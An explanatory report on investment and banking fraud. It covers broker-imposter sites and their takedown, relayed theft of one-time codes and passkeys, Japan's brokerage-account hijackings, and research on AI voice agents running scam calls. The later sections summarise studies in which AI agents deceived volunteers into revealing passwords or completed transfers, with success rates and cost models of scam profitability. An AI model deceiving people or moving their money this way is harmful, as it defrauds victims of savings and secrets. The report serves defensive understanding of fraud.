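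Investors should look up the firm where BrokerCheck says the broker works, not the firm named on the website. Suppose a website is for "Jane Doe Capital", but BrokerCheck says Jane Doe works for a large brokerage. The investor should find the large brokerage's form and call the number on it. If the call reaches the real Jane Doe, she can say whether the website is hers. If she has never heard of it, the investor has found the fraud and alerted her that someone is using her name. FINRA says that in most cases the real broker doesn't know.

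This is a call-back check that uses a phone number from an official source. A criminal could send a copy of the form with a different phone number, but finding the form on the SEC's site avoids that risk.

Searching the web for the broker's name, which FINRA also recommends, is a weaker check. If criminals own a domain in the broker's name and have created matching social media profiles, those pages may well appear in the results. The investor would then be comparing the criminals' contact details with a copy of the same details.

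Speaking to a broker by phone or video doesn't prove the broker's identity. The SEC treats a broker's refusal to talk this way as a warning sign, but says that criminals may impersonate a broker on the phone, on video or even in person.

### What AI tools change

Criminals were using websites to impersonate brokers before modern language models existed. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-30* (2020) describes sites that used a broker's name as the address and showed the broker's employment and exam history, along with a picture supposedly of the broker. Visitors could fill in a form with their name, email address and phone number. Criminals also phoned people and directed them to the sites. FINRA's *Information Notice* (2019) had already warned about sites that imitated whole firms, and described this as "not a new attack strategy".

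In the description of its *Financial Crimes Spotlight Webinar*, FINRA says AI has made these scams faster and more convincing, with better fake platforms and personas. Bryan Smith, FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress in April 2026 that generative AI lets criminals do in minutes what used to take large teams (*Statement of Bryan Smith*, 2026). He based that claim on a Microsoft report about digital threats in general. FINRA hasn't published a count of imposter sites made with AI, so it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from these tools.

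Language models probably help criminals more with building the site than with copying the broker's identity. Criminals could already copy the broker's biography from the register with little effort. They could also copy the broker's photograph, and a generated face might be less useful because an investor could compare it with a real picture of the broker. Designing the site and the fake account pages used to take some skill, but a language model can now write much of the code.

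Language models may change the reviews most. In the New Jersey case, the criminals had to invent satisfied customers and write comments for them. One person writing dozens of comments is likely to repeat phrases, but a model can vary the style and story. Image tools can also generate faces for the invented customers. The SEC advises investors never to rely solely on reviews or testimonials, and notes that criminals also pay people to appear in fake testimonial videos.

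In 2020, FINRA told firms that some of the fake sites contained poor grammar, misspellings or misused financial terms. Since it said this only of some sites, an investor could not count on finding mistakes even then. FINRA's 2026 advice still mentions typos, but adds that a polished appearance doesn't make a message legitimate.

Obvious mistakes on a website can become a much weaker sign of fraud when criminals use language models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of fake sites and 5% of genuine ones contain such mistakes, which makes them 12 times as common on fake sites. If criminals start using language models and only 10% of fake sites still contain mistakes, they are only twice as common there. Investors can then learn almost nothing from the absence of mistakes, because 90% of fake sites and 95% of genuine ones have none.

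Wrong contact details are still a much better sign of a fake website than spelling mistakes. Criminals can correct every mistake, but they can't use the real firm's phone number, because investors who rang it would reach the firm itself.

### How a firm gets a fake site removed

In January 2026 FINRA published instructions for brokerage firms, the *Imposter Website Takedown Toolkit*. The main steps are:

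1. The firm and its brokers set up alerts for their names, together with words such as "broker", and regularly search for fake sites and social media profiles.
2. When they find a suspicious site, they look at it through an isolated browser or an archived copy, because visiting it directly could infect a computer or let the criminals track them. They take screenshots of whole pages before the site changes, and keep any messages from the criminals or reports from victims.
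3. They find the registrar, the company through which the criminals registered the domain name, using a lookup tool from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. They then email the registrar's abuse contact and ask it to suspend the site. The firm can complain of trademark infringement, and the broker can complain of impersonation and identity theft.
4. If the registrar refuses, they ask the hosting provider, the company that stores the site's content.
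5. If the registrar doesn't respond, they can complain to ICANN with evidence of its inaction, or have a lawyer write to the registrar or the host.

FINRA also tells firms to report the site to law enforcement, regulators, browser makers and search engines. A browser warning can protect some visitors while the site is still up. The firm can also post a warning on its own website.

Registrars typically respond to complaints about fake sites within 24 to 48 hours, according to FINRA, though the response could be a refusal. If a broker finds a fake site after it has been up for a month, the criminals have already had a month to find victims, however quickly the registrar acts. Removing the site also does little for investors who are already talking to the criminals on WhatsApp or by phone.

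Some hosting companies may not cooperate in removing these sites. American Banker reports that a DomainTools researcher, posing as a customer, asked a hosting reseller about putting up a "financial service" site. A representative told the researcher to register with fake information and promised "no suspension". The company disputed DomainTools' account of its business. It said it hosted more than 3 million sites, couldn't monitor them all, and took fraudulent ones down when people reported them.

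### Removing sites in large numbers

FINRA also looks for fake sites itself, and Smith told Congress that its searches led to nearly 500 takedowns in a year. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the council of provincial and territorial securities regulators, report in *Digital Enforcement* that they and the national self-regulator removed 3,961 websites, with 6,918 web addresses in total, between 5 June and 23 November 2025. This much larger total covers fake investment platforms and crypto scams of every kind, while the FINRA takedowns Smith described mostly concern sites that impersonate brokers and their firms.

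The Canadian regulators identified the sites with a new tool, and Ontario's regulator led the work to buy and test it, according to *Canadian securities regulators’ new capability disarms more than 3,900 fraudulent investment websites*. The total reached 7,586 sites by 12 February 2026, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Canadian securities regulators’ release updated numbers on disarming more than 7,500 fraudulent* (2026). That is about 45 sites a day after 23 November, up from 23 a day before. Lexpert's *Canadian Securities Administrators pulled the plug on over 10,000 malicious websites* gives a total of 11,728 for 2025–2026.

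The regulators may have become better at finding sites, or criminals may have been making more of them. The announcements don't include how many new sites appeared or how long each stayed up, and both figures would also be needed to tell whether the removals are reducing fraud.

They don't include the cost of a removal either, so the figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a site takes $20 for a domain name and hosting, plus ten hours of work at $10 an hour, for a total of $120. If a firm's employee spends two hours at $50 an hour documenting the site and getting it removed, the removal costs $100, slightly less than the site. If AI tools cut the building work to half an hour, a new site costs only $25, a quarter of the cost of removing it. To match that cost, the firm would have to cut its own work to half an hour per site, which would probably require automated searches and standard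 letters.

As with cheaper calls, the saving would hardly change the profit of a scam that takes large sums. In the New Jersey case, the alleged $2.9 million averages about $132,000 for each of the 22 brokers, while the saving is $95 per site. However, cheaper sites would be easier to replace after a removal.

Removals may be worthwhile even when they cost more than new sites. If a firm had removed one of these sites before it attracted anyone, and the criminals hadn't replaced it, the removal would have saved investors the same $132,000 on average, more than a thousand times the $100 in the example. A removal also breaks the links in any YouTube comments that point to the site, so the criminals have to write new comments as well as build a new site. The saving would be much smaller if they could do both within a day or two. The group that DomainTools investigated could put up new sites quickly,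 and the firms it impersonated would have had to find and report each one.

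## Fake security alerts and stolen sign-in codes

Phishing is the use of fake messages and websites to collect passwords and other secrets. Unlike a fake broker's website, which may have to keep an investor interested for weeks, a fake bank sign-in page only has to fool a customer for a minute or two, so removing it usually comes too late. Much of the harm happens within hours of the emails going out, according to industry guidelines quoted in *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向* (Hiratsuka [平塚], 2025), a talk on the state of phishing in Japan.

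### From the alert to the wire transfer

Scammers collect passwords and one-time codes through fake web pages as well as over the phone. The FBI's November 2025 alert on account takeovers describes messages that warn of suspicious payments and link to such a page. The customer enters the details there, believing that this will report the fraud or block further payments.

Codes usually expire within minutes, so the criminal has to sign in while the customer is still on the phone or the fake page. The same method works on payroll accounts and health savings accounts, and some victims are businesses.

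In the version with the firearms purchase and the fake police officer, the customer worries about being a suspect as well as losing money. Someone who would refuse to give a bank employee a password might give it to the police, and each caller makes the other more believable.

Search advertisements for fake sign-in pages work on people who only want to check a balance and whom no scammer has contacted, so advice about suspicious calls doesn't help them. The FBI recommends bookmarking the real sign-in page and using the bookmark every time.

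Victims who act quickly may get some money back. The FBI tells them to ask their bank to recall the transfer and to provide a "hold harmless letter", in which the sending bank typically promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if returning the money turns out to be a mistake.

### What $51,000 per complaint means

The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeovers between January and late November 2025, with losses of more than $262 million. That is about $51,000 per complaint, but a typical victim may have lost much less, because a few emptied company accounts could raise the average. For example, if 90 out of every 100 victims lost $5,000 each and the other ten lost $469,000 each, the average would still be about $51,000. The average in the FBI's annual figures is higher, which suggests that it also depends a good deal on which complaints are counted.

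The average is even less informative about a typical attempt, because most people who ignore a fake alert have no reason to complain to the FBI. Nobody knows what proportion of attempts lead to a complaint, but if it were one in 1,000, the average loss per attempt would be about $51.

### What a one-time code proves

A one-time code proves that the customer's phone received it, but not who is typing it or whether the customer first typed it on another site. Criminals can therefore relay a sign-in without speaking to anyone. The customer types a password on a fake bank site, which passes it to the real one. The real bank texts a code, and the customer types that into the fake site too. Hiratsuka calls this real-time phishing and considers it difficult to counter. Fraudulent transfers from Japanese online bank accounts reached a record ¥8.73 billion in 2023, in 5,578 cases. Cases fell by 22%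 in 2024, but losses hardly changed.

A code can come from a different service than the customer thinks. In September 2025, criminals in Japan sent fake requests to fill in the national census. The fake census site asked for a phone number, and people who entered one received a genuine code from an online service they weren't using. Anyone who typed the code into the site helped the criminals pass that service's identity check.

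Sign-in codes are still worth having because a criminal who has only bought a list of stolen passwords can't get into an account that also needs a code. The criminal must also reach the customer at the right moment. This raises c in the cost model, though automated calls that ask for the code may lower it again.

### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the code with a calculation on the customer's device. The method has five steps, shown here for a bank whose site is at "bank.example".

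1. When the customer sets up the passkey, the device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, stores the bank's address with it, and sends the public key to the bank. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so stealing it from the bank is useless.
2. When the customer wants to sign in, the bank sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser checks that the address of the page matches the address stored with the passkey. If it does, the customer unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
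4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

If r is the challenge and a is the address of the page, the device calculates

s = Sign(private key, r, a)

and the bank accepts s only if it matches the public key, r and the bank's own address. A criminal who records s can't use it later, because the next sign-in will have a different r.

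If the customer lands on a fake page at "bank-alerts.example", the criminal can start a sign-in at the real bank and pass the bank's challenge to the customer's browser. But the customer has no passkey for "bank-alerts.example", and the browser won't let a page at that address use the one for "bank.example". Even if a faulty browser signed the challenge for the fake page, the signed data would include the fake address, and the bank would reject it.

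The fake page fails even if it completely convinces the customer. A scam caller fails too, because there is no code for the customer to read out.

Sign-in codes don't protect customers who enter them on a fake login page, but passkeys are designed to. The FBI is therefore too broad when it warns that multi-factor authentication, which means asking for something more than a password, "will not protect you if you land on a fraudulent login page". *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages*, a report by the American email-security company Proofpoint, recommends FIDO, the family of standards behind passkeys, or physical security keys.

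### Ways around a passkey

Many banks that offer passkeys also let customers sign in with a code, for instance on a borrowed computer. Scammers can then use a fake page to tell customers that passkeys are unavailable and ask for the code. A customer who adds a passkey is no safer from a relayed sign-in as long as the bank still accepts codes for that account.

| What the criminal tries | Password and code | Passkey only | Passkey, with a code as fallback |
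|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen password | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Asking for the code by phone | Can work | Fails | Can work |
| Relaying the sign-in through a fake site | Can work | Fails | Can work |
| Persuading the customer to pay | Can work | Can work | Can work |

Account recovery is a similar problem, because the bank has to let customers back in when they lose their phones. If a texted code is enough to set up a new passkey, a criminal can tell the bank that the phone is lost, then call the customer and ask for the code, perhaps saying that it cancels an intruder's access. A bank can limit the damage by holding back large payments from a newly added device, though this annoys customers who really have bought a new phone. Many phones copy passkeys to the owner's other devices through an Apple or Google account, so the customer has to protect that account as well.

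Malicious software on the customer's own computer is a further risk, because it may be able to act after the customer has signed in.

A passkey also doesn't prevent the "safe account" scam, in which customers make the payment themselves. Some banks' apps show whether a call is really from the bank, which may help. Otherwise, whether the customer gets a refund depends on local rules.

### Japan's hijacked brokerage accounts

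In early 2025, Japanese investors began to find that someone had sold their shares and bought others they had never heard of. Criminals had stolen their sign-in details, largely through fake emails and websites in brokers' names. Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (金融庁), publishes monthly figures in *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). The totals are as follows.

| Period | Unauthorised sign-ins | Sign-ins that led to trades | Shares sold (¥ billion) | Shares bought (¥ billion) |
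|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 2,562 | 1,038 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| April–June 2025 | 10,752 | 6,387 | 300.9 | 263.3 |
| July–September 2025 | 2,871 | 1,778 | 58.4 | 54.0 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,521 | 648 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 703 | 438 | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 707 | 309 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

In 2025, 9,851 unauthorised sign-ins led to trades. Criminals sold about ¥395 billion of customers' shares and bought about ¥347 billion of other shares. The latest figures may still rise, because brokers and customers take time to discover cases. The Japan Times reported 2,289 cases for May 2025, and the agency's count for that month has since grown to 2,440.

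The criminals traded shares in the hijacked accounts because withdrawing money from a Japanese brokerage account would have required a bank account in the victim's name, according to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*, an article on Nippon.com. They first bought thinly traded shares for themselves. They then signed in to the hijacked accounts, sold the victims' holdings and used the proceeds to buy the same thinly traded shares in bulk. This raised the price, and the criminals sold their own shares. In one case, a stock's trading volume rose from its usual tens of thousands of shares a day to 4.46 million on 26 March and 3.31 million the day after.

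In a hypothetical case, criminals buy 10,000 shares in a company at ¥300 each. They then sell everything in a customer's account for ¥5 million and use the money to buy 10,000 shares in the same company at an average of ¥500. Meanwhile, they sell their own shares at that price, making ¥2 million. When the price drops back to ¥300, the customer's shares are worth ¥3 million, a loss of ¥2 million.

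The agency would record this case as ¥5 million sold and ¥5 million bought, so its figures measure trading rather than losses. Hiratsuka adds the two columns together, giving about ¥711 billion for ten months, and compares the total with ¥8.73 billion a year of fraudulent bank transfers and ¥55.5 billion of credit card fraud. This is misleading because the bank and card figures are actual losses, and a fair comparison would need a number much smaller than ¥711 billion.

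This way of making money also avoids most of the laundering in the cost model. The criminals don't need mules, because their profit comes from an ordinary sale of shares in their own trading account. Other investors who owned the shares also made money, and brokers said they couldn't tell who had driven up the price on purpose. Some brokers stopped taking buy orders for certain Chinese, American and Japanese shares, according to Claims Journal's *Hackers Manipulate Markets in $700 Million Illicit Trading Spree* (2025). Bloomberg's *Japan Brokers Seek to Identify Hackers After Fraud Surges* (2025) reported that in August 2025 a panel of the Japan Securities Dealers Association, the brokers' industry body, was preparing to discuss whether its members could identify the criminals' accounts and act against them.

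The method wasn't new. Tani (谷, 2025), in *今後の証券業界において求められる不正アクセス等防止策とは*, notes that criminals had already used hijacked American accounts to trade shares and options.

### What customers got back

At first, customers had little reason to expect compensation for unauthorized trades. Rakuten Securities, one of the largest online brokers, said that the industry generally treats trades made after a valid sign-in as the customer's own, according to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Rakuten Securities' Response to the Surge in Unauthorized Trading Incidents*. In May 2025, however, the Japan Securities Dealers Association said that ten major brokers would pay some compensation regardless of their contract terms.

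Compensation depended on the broker. The Japan Times reported that Nomura Securities and four other traditional firms planned to restore accounts fully, while Matsui Securities would cover half the damage, including damage from the sale of existing shares. SBI Securities and Rakuten wouldn't compensate customers for those sales, reasoning that the proceeds were still in the account, but would add ¥10,000 as an apology. SBI's parent company put the cost of repaying half of customers' damages at about ¥8 billion, according to FilingReader's *SBI Holdings to pay 8bn yen compensating phishing victims* (2025), an automated summary of company filings. This suggests that SBI agreed to share damages of around ¥16 billion.

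These differences affect how much the customer in the example above gets back. Suppose the original shares have risen from ¥5 million to ¥6 million since the criminals sold them. A broker that restores the account gives back shares worth ¥6 million. If the broker instead covers half the ¥2 million loss on the new shares, the customer has ¥4 million, made up of ¥1 million in compensation and the ¥3 million of shares left in the account.

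Brokers have also become stricter about later cases. SMBC Nikko in principle restored accounts if the theft happened before it made codes compulsory. For later thefts, it decides case by case and may refuse, depending on how customers kept their passwords and set up their security (SMBC日興証券, *フィッシング詐欺等による不正アクセス被害への補償対応について*, 2025). A customer who typed a code into a fake site could therefore receive less compensation than an earlier victim who had no code.

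### From codes to phishing-resistant sign-in

By 7 July 2025, 79 Japanese brokers had decided to make multi-factor authentication compulsory, which for many customers meant a password and a code. Account hijackings that led to trades fell from 2,440 in May to 920 in June, then were 929 in July. These figures suggest that codes helped for a while and then stopped helping. Trend Micro's (トレンドマイクロ) *多要素認証の必須化後も減っていない「証券口座乗っ取り」の現状* (2025) argued that compulsory codes had not reduced the hijackings, but its figures ended in May.

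In the campaigns that Proofpoint observed up to April 2025, a ready-made kit for running fake sites, called CoGUI, collected passwords and card details but not sign-in codes. A newer kit that could get past multi-factor sign-in then appeared, according to Sohta (増田, 2025), a Proofpoint employee, in *「敵」を知る 生成AIにより崩壊した言語壁と日本を狙う詐欺メールの急増*, a presentation to a Japanese government working group.

Another reason, according to Hiratsuka, is that the fake emails kept arriving. Mail systems can check whether a message comes from the domain it claims, or whether the sending server is set up properly. Some of the fake broker emails probably failed such a check, but most mail programs don't show readers the result. Hiratsuka wants companies to use a system that displays their logo only beside emails that pass.

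In October 2025 the Financial Services Agency (2025) changed its guidelines to require phishing-resistant sign-in, such as passkeys, and asked brokers to have it in place by the end of June 2026 "in principle". In its replies to comments on the rule, the Financial Services Agency (金融庁, 2025) says the requirement covers trades, withdrawals and changes to the account that receives withdrawals. A service for viewing balances may do without it if the design makes those operations impossible, but not if the customer simply never uses them.

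It is too early to credit the new rule with the fall in cases. Most of the fall came before the deadline, though some brokers may have acted early. In January 2026 the Financial Services Agency (2026) was still asking the dealers' association to monitor compliance. The amounts also rose again for a time. In March 2026 criminals sold ¥15.9 billion of shares through only 121 unauthorized accesses.

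Criminals who got into an account were about as successful as before. In 2025, 56% of unauthorised sign-ins led to trades, compared with 53% in the first half of 2026. The number of cases therefore fell mainly because fewer criminals got in. Better sign-in security, better filtering or fewer attacks could each explain that drop.

### Did language models remove Japan's language barrier?

Several people have blamed the wave on AI. They argue that Japanese is hard for foreigners to write, so clumsy emails used to give foreign criminals away, and that language models have removed this protection. The claim comes mostly from Proofpoint. The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* quotes its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, as saying "that barrier that Japan used to have is no longer". Kalember supported this with an example of a request a criminal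 could make to a chatbot, which shows that language models could remove the barrier but not that they have. The Nippon.com article makes the same argument without data.

Sohta reports that Japan was the target of 4.3% of the new email attacks Proofpoint saw worldwide in 2023, 21.0% in 2024 and 83.3% in 2025. An earlier figure of 81.4%, for May 2025, covered only the 240 million out of 770 million emails that had sender data (The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025)).

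The rise is very large, even though Proofpoint sees only part of the world's email. But these figures count emails sent to Japan and don't show who or what wrote them. In October 2025, 136 of the 712 campaigns that Proofpoint observed (19%) targeted Japan, but they accounted for 80.7% of the attacks. If "attacks" means emails, the average campaign against Japan was about 18 times as large as the average campaign elsewhere.

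I think this is the biggest problem for the claim, because a huge mailing doesn't need much writing.

If a gang pays a translator $200 for one good Japanese email and sends it to 10 million people, the translation costs $0.00002 per email. Getting the translation for free would hardly change the gang's profits. CoGUI phishing campaigns ranged from hundreds of thousands of emails to tens of millions. The fake sites also need little original Japanese, since criminals can copy the text of the real ones. A language model would save more money on writing varied messages that get past filters, or on replying to individual customers.

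The timing fits the CoGUI kit at least as well as it fits language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Japan's share of attacks was still 4.3% in 2023. Proofpoint dates CoGUI to at least October 2024 and counted more than 172 million CoGUI emails in January 2025. Language models also write Korean and Thai, so if they had lowered language barriers generally, attacks should have surged in many countries, even if criminals needed time to adopt the models. Instead, more than 80% of the attacks were aimed at Japan.

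There is some evidence that language used to be a barrier. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, found that English was the most common language in phishing attacks on Japanese financial firms' customer data since 2021. But Proofpoint itself says that mass phishing of Japan "is not new", and it had described similar campaigns in Japanese in 2020. Hiratsuka traces the growth to causes that don't depend on AI: mass mailings from about 2018, the move to online shopping during the pandemic, and Japan's weak email filtering.

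CoGUI's users are probably Chinese speakers. In Sohta's data, their emails drop sharply over the Lunar New Year holiday, which suggests that people still ran the campaigns. Google Cloud reports that several Chinese-language phishing services have adopted AI, but its main example, a kit called Darcula, uses AI to copy websites. Proofpoint found no link between Darcula and CoGUI, and couldn't confirm that CoGUI caused the brokerage thefts.

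Proofpoint also sells protection against these emails. One of its executives repeated the language claim to Computer Weekly while saying that the company's business in the region was growing three times as fast as its business worldwide. The claim may still be true, and language models have very likely improved some of the emails. But low security at brokers, a cheap kit and a new way to make money from hijacked accounts explain most of the wave, even without language models.

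### What the Coinbase thieves knew

A caller who knows the customer's balance is more believable than an email in good Japanese. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says that the thieves got no passwords and couldn't move funds directly. They wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them crypto.

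The records included names, addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories, according to The Hacker News (2025). Without using AI, a caller with such a record can greet a customer by name, quote a recent transaction and then report a suspicious one. Many people would take this as proof that the call was genuine, because they assume only Coinbase could have this information.

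The theft affected less than 1% of Coinbase's 9.7 million monthly customers, or fewer than 97,000 people. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million (Fortune, 2025), which is at least $1,850 for each affected customer.

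The cost model shows why criminals will pay for such records. In the earlier invented example, cutting the cost of a contact from $2 to $0.40 turned a loss into a profit of $0.30 per contact. Suppose the scammer instead keeps the human callers at $2 per contact and spends another $2 per contact on stolen records, which raises the share of customers who pay from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The profit is then $3 per contact, ten times the profit from the cheaper calls.

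## Two experiments with automated scam calls

A voice agent is a language model connected to speech recognition and synthetic speech so it can hold a phone call. To replace a human caller in an account takeover, it has to get a password and a code from the customer, then use them to move the money before the code expires. Two teams published early measurements in 2024. One tested whether an agent could move the money, and the other whether it could get people to reveal secrets.

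### Moving the money

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected a voice agent to a web browser and had it try five common scams, five times each. A researcher played a credulous victim who gave the agent the passwords and codes it asked for. The websites were real, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent achieved its goal there, such as completing a transfer at Bank of America.

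| Scam | Successes in five attempts | Browser actions | Seconds | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success, if failures cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto transfer | 2 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Stealing a Gmail sign-in | 3 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| Stealing an Instagram sign-in | 2 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 | $12.55 |
| Fake tax official asking for a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 | $0.85 |

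The agent succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts, or 36%. The team reported costs only for successful runs, which makes the scams look cheaper than they were. The last column corrects this by dividing the cost of a successful run by the success rate, assuming that a failed run costs as much. A bank transfer that costs $2.51 per run and works one time in five therefore costs $2.51 / 0.2 = $12.55 per theft.

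That figure is very rough, because it rests on one successful transfer in five attempts. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

In the successful transfer, 20 of the 26 actions came after the victim had read out the one-time code. Some were retries, because the agent failed once to find the recipient and twice to enter the amount. Most of the cost came from the text of the bank's web pages, which the model had to read to navigate the site. In many of the other scams, the agent failed mostly because it misheard something, such as a username or password. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to do better, and a current one very likely would, since theirs used a model from 2024.

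The 36% is the success rate with a victim who has already decided to cooperate, since the experiment did not test persuasion. It is very different from p in the cost model, which is the share of all contacts who pay. The bank transfer would have failed if the account had accepted only a passkey.

### Getting people to reveal secrets

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), later published as *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested persuasion on 240 paid volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and received both public and sensitive information about it.

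The team's voice agent then phoned each volunteer three times, as a different character each time. Two characters, such as a courier who needed an address for a parcel, asked only for public information. The other asked for a secret, either the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number. The calls came in random order, and the team didn't tell the volunteers that the callers were machines.

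The volunteers were in four groups of 60, and each group received a stronger warning than the one before.

| What the team told the volunteers | Revealed the secret | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) | $0.50 |
| Secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | $0.66 |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) | $1.00 |
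| A stronger reminder, and the news that phone scammers had already attacked the company | 20 of 60 (33%) | $1.16 |

Overall, 124 volunteers (52%) revealed the secret. Fewer gave away passwords (35 of 80) than the chief executive's number (49 of 80).

The scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about $0.385 each. Without a warning, 77% succeeded, so each success cost $0.50. With the strongest warning, 33% succeeded, and the cost per success rose to about $1.16. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that this increase could deter criminals, but that seems unlikely when a stolen password can be worth hundreds of dollars. The warnings matter more for reducing the number of victims, which the strongest one cut by more than half.

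The team's averages imply that a failed call lasted about 127 seconds and cost $0.46, compared with 92 seconds and $0.31 for a successful one, probably because the agent kept trying when a volunteer resisted. If failed bank transfer calls also cost more than successful ones, the $12.55 figure is too low. In a real campaign, though, many people would hang up within seconds, and those calls would cost very little.

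Of the 116 volunteers who kept the secret, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address instead of refusing outright, and the agent then hung up. This worked for much the same reason that a call-back check does.

The success rates are probably much higher than a criminal could expect. The volunteers had signed up to take phone calls, they were playing someone whose job was to be helpful, and they lost nothing by revealing invented secrets. They were also protecting an employer rather than their own savings, and none of the callers posed as a regulator or the volunteer's own bank. People may guard their own accounts more carefully, but a caller who says their savings are in danger can also frighten them more than one from an imaginary company's IT department.

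Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, avoided some of these problems by running ten phone-scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. Caller-ID spoofing significantly affected whether people revealed their Social Security numbers. The experiment with the secretaries did not vary the displayed number, so it could have understated the danger from spoofing.

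The cost of each theft depends heavily on how often the calls succeed. In an invented example, only one bank customer in 100 behaves like the volunteers who got the strongest warning, everyone else refuses, and each call still costs $0.385. Getting a password and code would then cost the scammer about $116 instead of $1.16. If the agent could turn only one in five of those into a transfer, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, each theft would cost about $590. After another $300 for laundering, a $1,000 theft would leave the scammer about $110. But $590 is less than 1% of $76,500, the average loss in the FBI's account-takeover complaints.

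### Newer voices and a larger sample

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked how they would respond. The scam calls came from six AI voice systems and from human speakers. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply.

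The compliance rate depended heavily on the story. It was 36% when a cloned voice played the participant's sister in distress and roughly 10% for a fake call from Mastercard. The second figure is calculated from the team's report that the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister as for Mastercard. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so the sister's odds were 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56 and Mastercard's were about 0.11.

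The Mastercard call is the closest thing in these experiments to a bank's fake security alert, so 10% is a better starting estimate of p for this kind of scam than 16.5%, and far better than the 77% for unwarned secretaries. It is still likely to be too high, because it includes people who were unsure and because everyone in the study listened to or read the call, whereas many real customers don't answer unknown numbers. On the other hand, nobody in the study faced a caller who could answer objections, which may have lowered the figure.

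Heiding and colleagues also compared AI callers with human ones, which Figueiredo and colleagues had not done. The best AI voices were rated about the same as human voices, and occasionally slightly better. How persuasive a caller seemed predicted compliance better than whether the caller sounded human. The researchers found no sign of superhuman persuasion, so they conclude that today's danger comes mainly from the low cost of automated calls.

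### What a human caller costs

If an AI caller is about as persuasive as a human one, the cheaper one will make more profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scammer who paid human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour. Since the scam's revenue can't be negative, each caller must cost at least $27 an hour. A 109-second call, the average in the experiment with the secretaries, would then cost at least $0.82, about twice as much as a call by the voice agent.

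Many scammers pay far less than American wages, so the table adds two invented wages, including the $10 an hour used in earlier examples. The last column gives the cost model's break-even rate, again assuming a $1,000 loss, 30% of which goes to laundering.

| Caller | Cost per hour of conversation | Cost per 109-second call | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the American cost | $27.00 | $0.82 | 1 in 850 |
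| Voice agent in the 2024 experiment | $12.70 | $0.385 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Person at $10 an hour | $10.00 | $0.30 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Person at $2 an hour | $2.00 | $0.06 | 1 in 11,500 |

On these figures, the 2024 agent was cheaper than an American caller but more expensive than a caller earning $10 an hour. The comparison favors the human callers, though, because it treats all their paid time as talking time, and cold callers spend much of the day waiting for people to pick up. Excluding the phone line, which costs about the same for a person as for a machine, a human caller is cheaper than the agent only if they talk for at least 86% of their paid time at $10 an hour, or at least 17% at $2 an hour.

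For a gang that forces trafficked people to make calls, the agent may not have saved anything in 2024. Heiding has pointed out that in the team's earlier email study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. But emails don't need a synthetic voice, which accounted for 72% of the cost of a call in the experiment with the secretaries. If synthetic speech halved in price and nothing else changed, the call would cost about $0.25, making the agent cheaper than the person paid $10 an hour.

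The newer estimates suggest that scam calls with AI voices are now close to breaking even or slightly profitable. Heiding and colleagues found that three of the six voice systems would earn a scammer $1 to $3 an hour, while the other three would lose money. Profits this small could become losses if the success rate fell slightly, or multiply if generating speech became cheaper.

They also estimate that building such a system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At the most profitable system's rate, one line making calls day and night would earn this back in 226 days. A hundred lines would earn it back in just over two days, provided that the scammer had enough phone numbers and people to call. A gang using human callers would need a hundred of them to make that many calls at once.

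### Recognising a synthetic voice

People might be able to protect themselves if they could hear that a caller was a machine. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 Americans could tell, using 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. The clips were the openings of four scam calls. A human and a synthetic voice each read every script twice, once calmly and once urgently.

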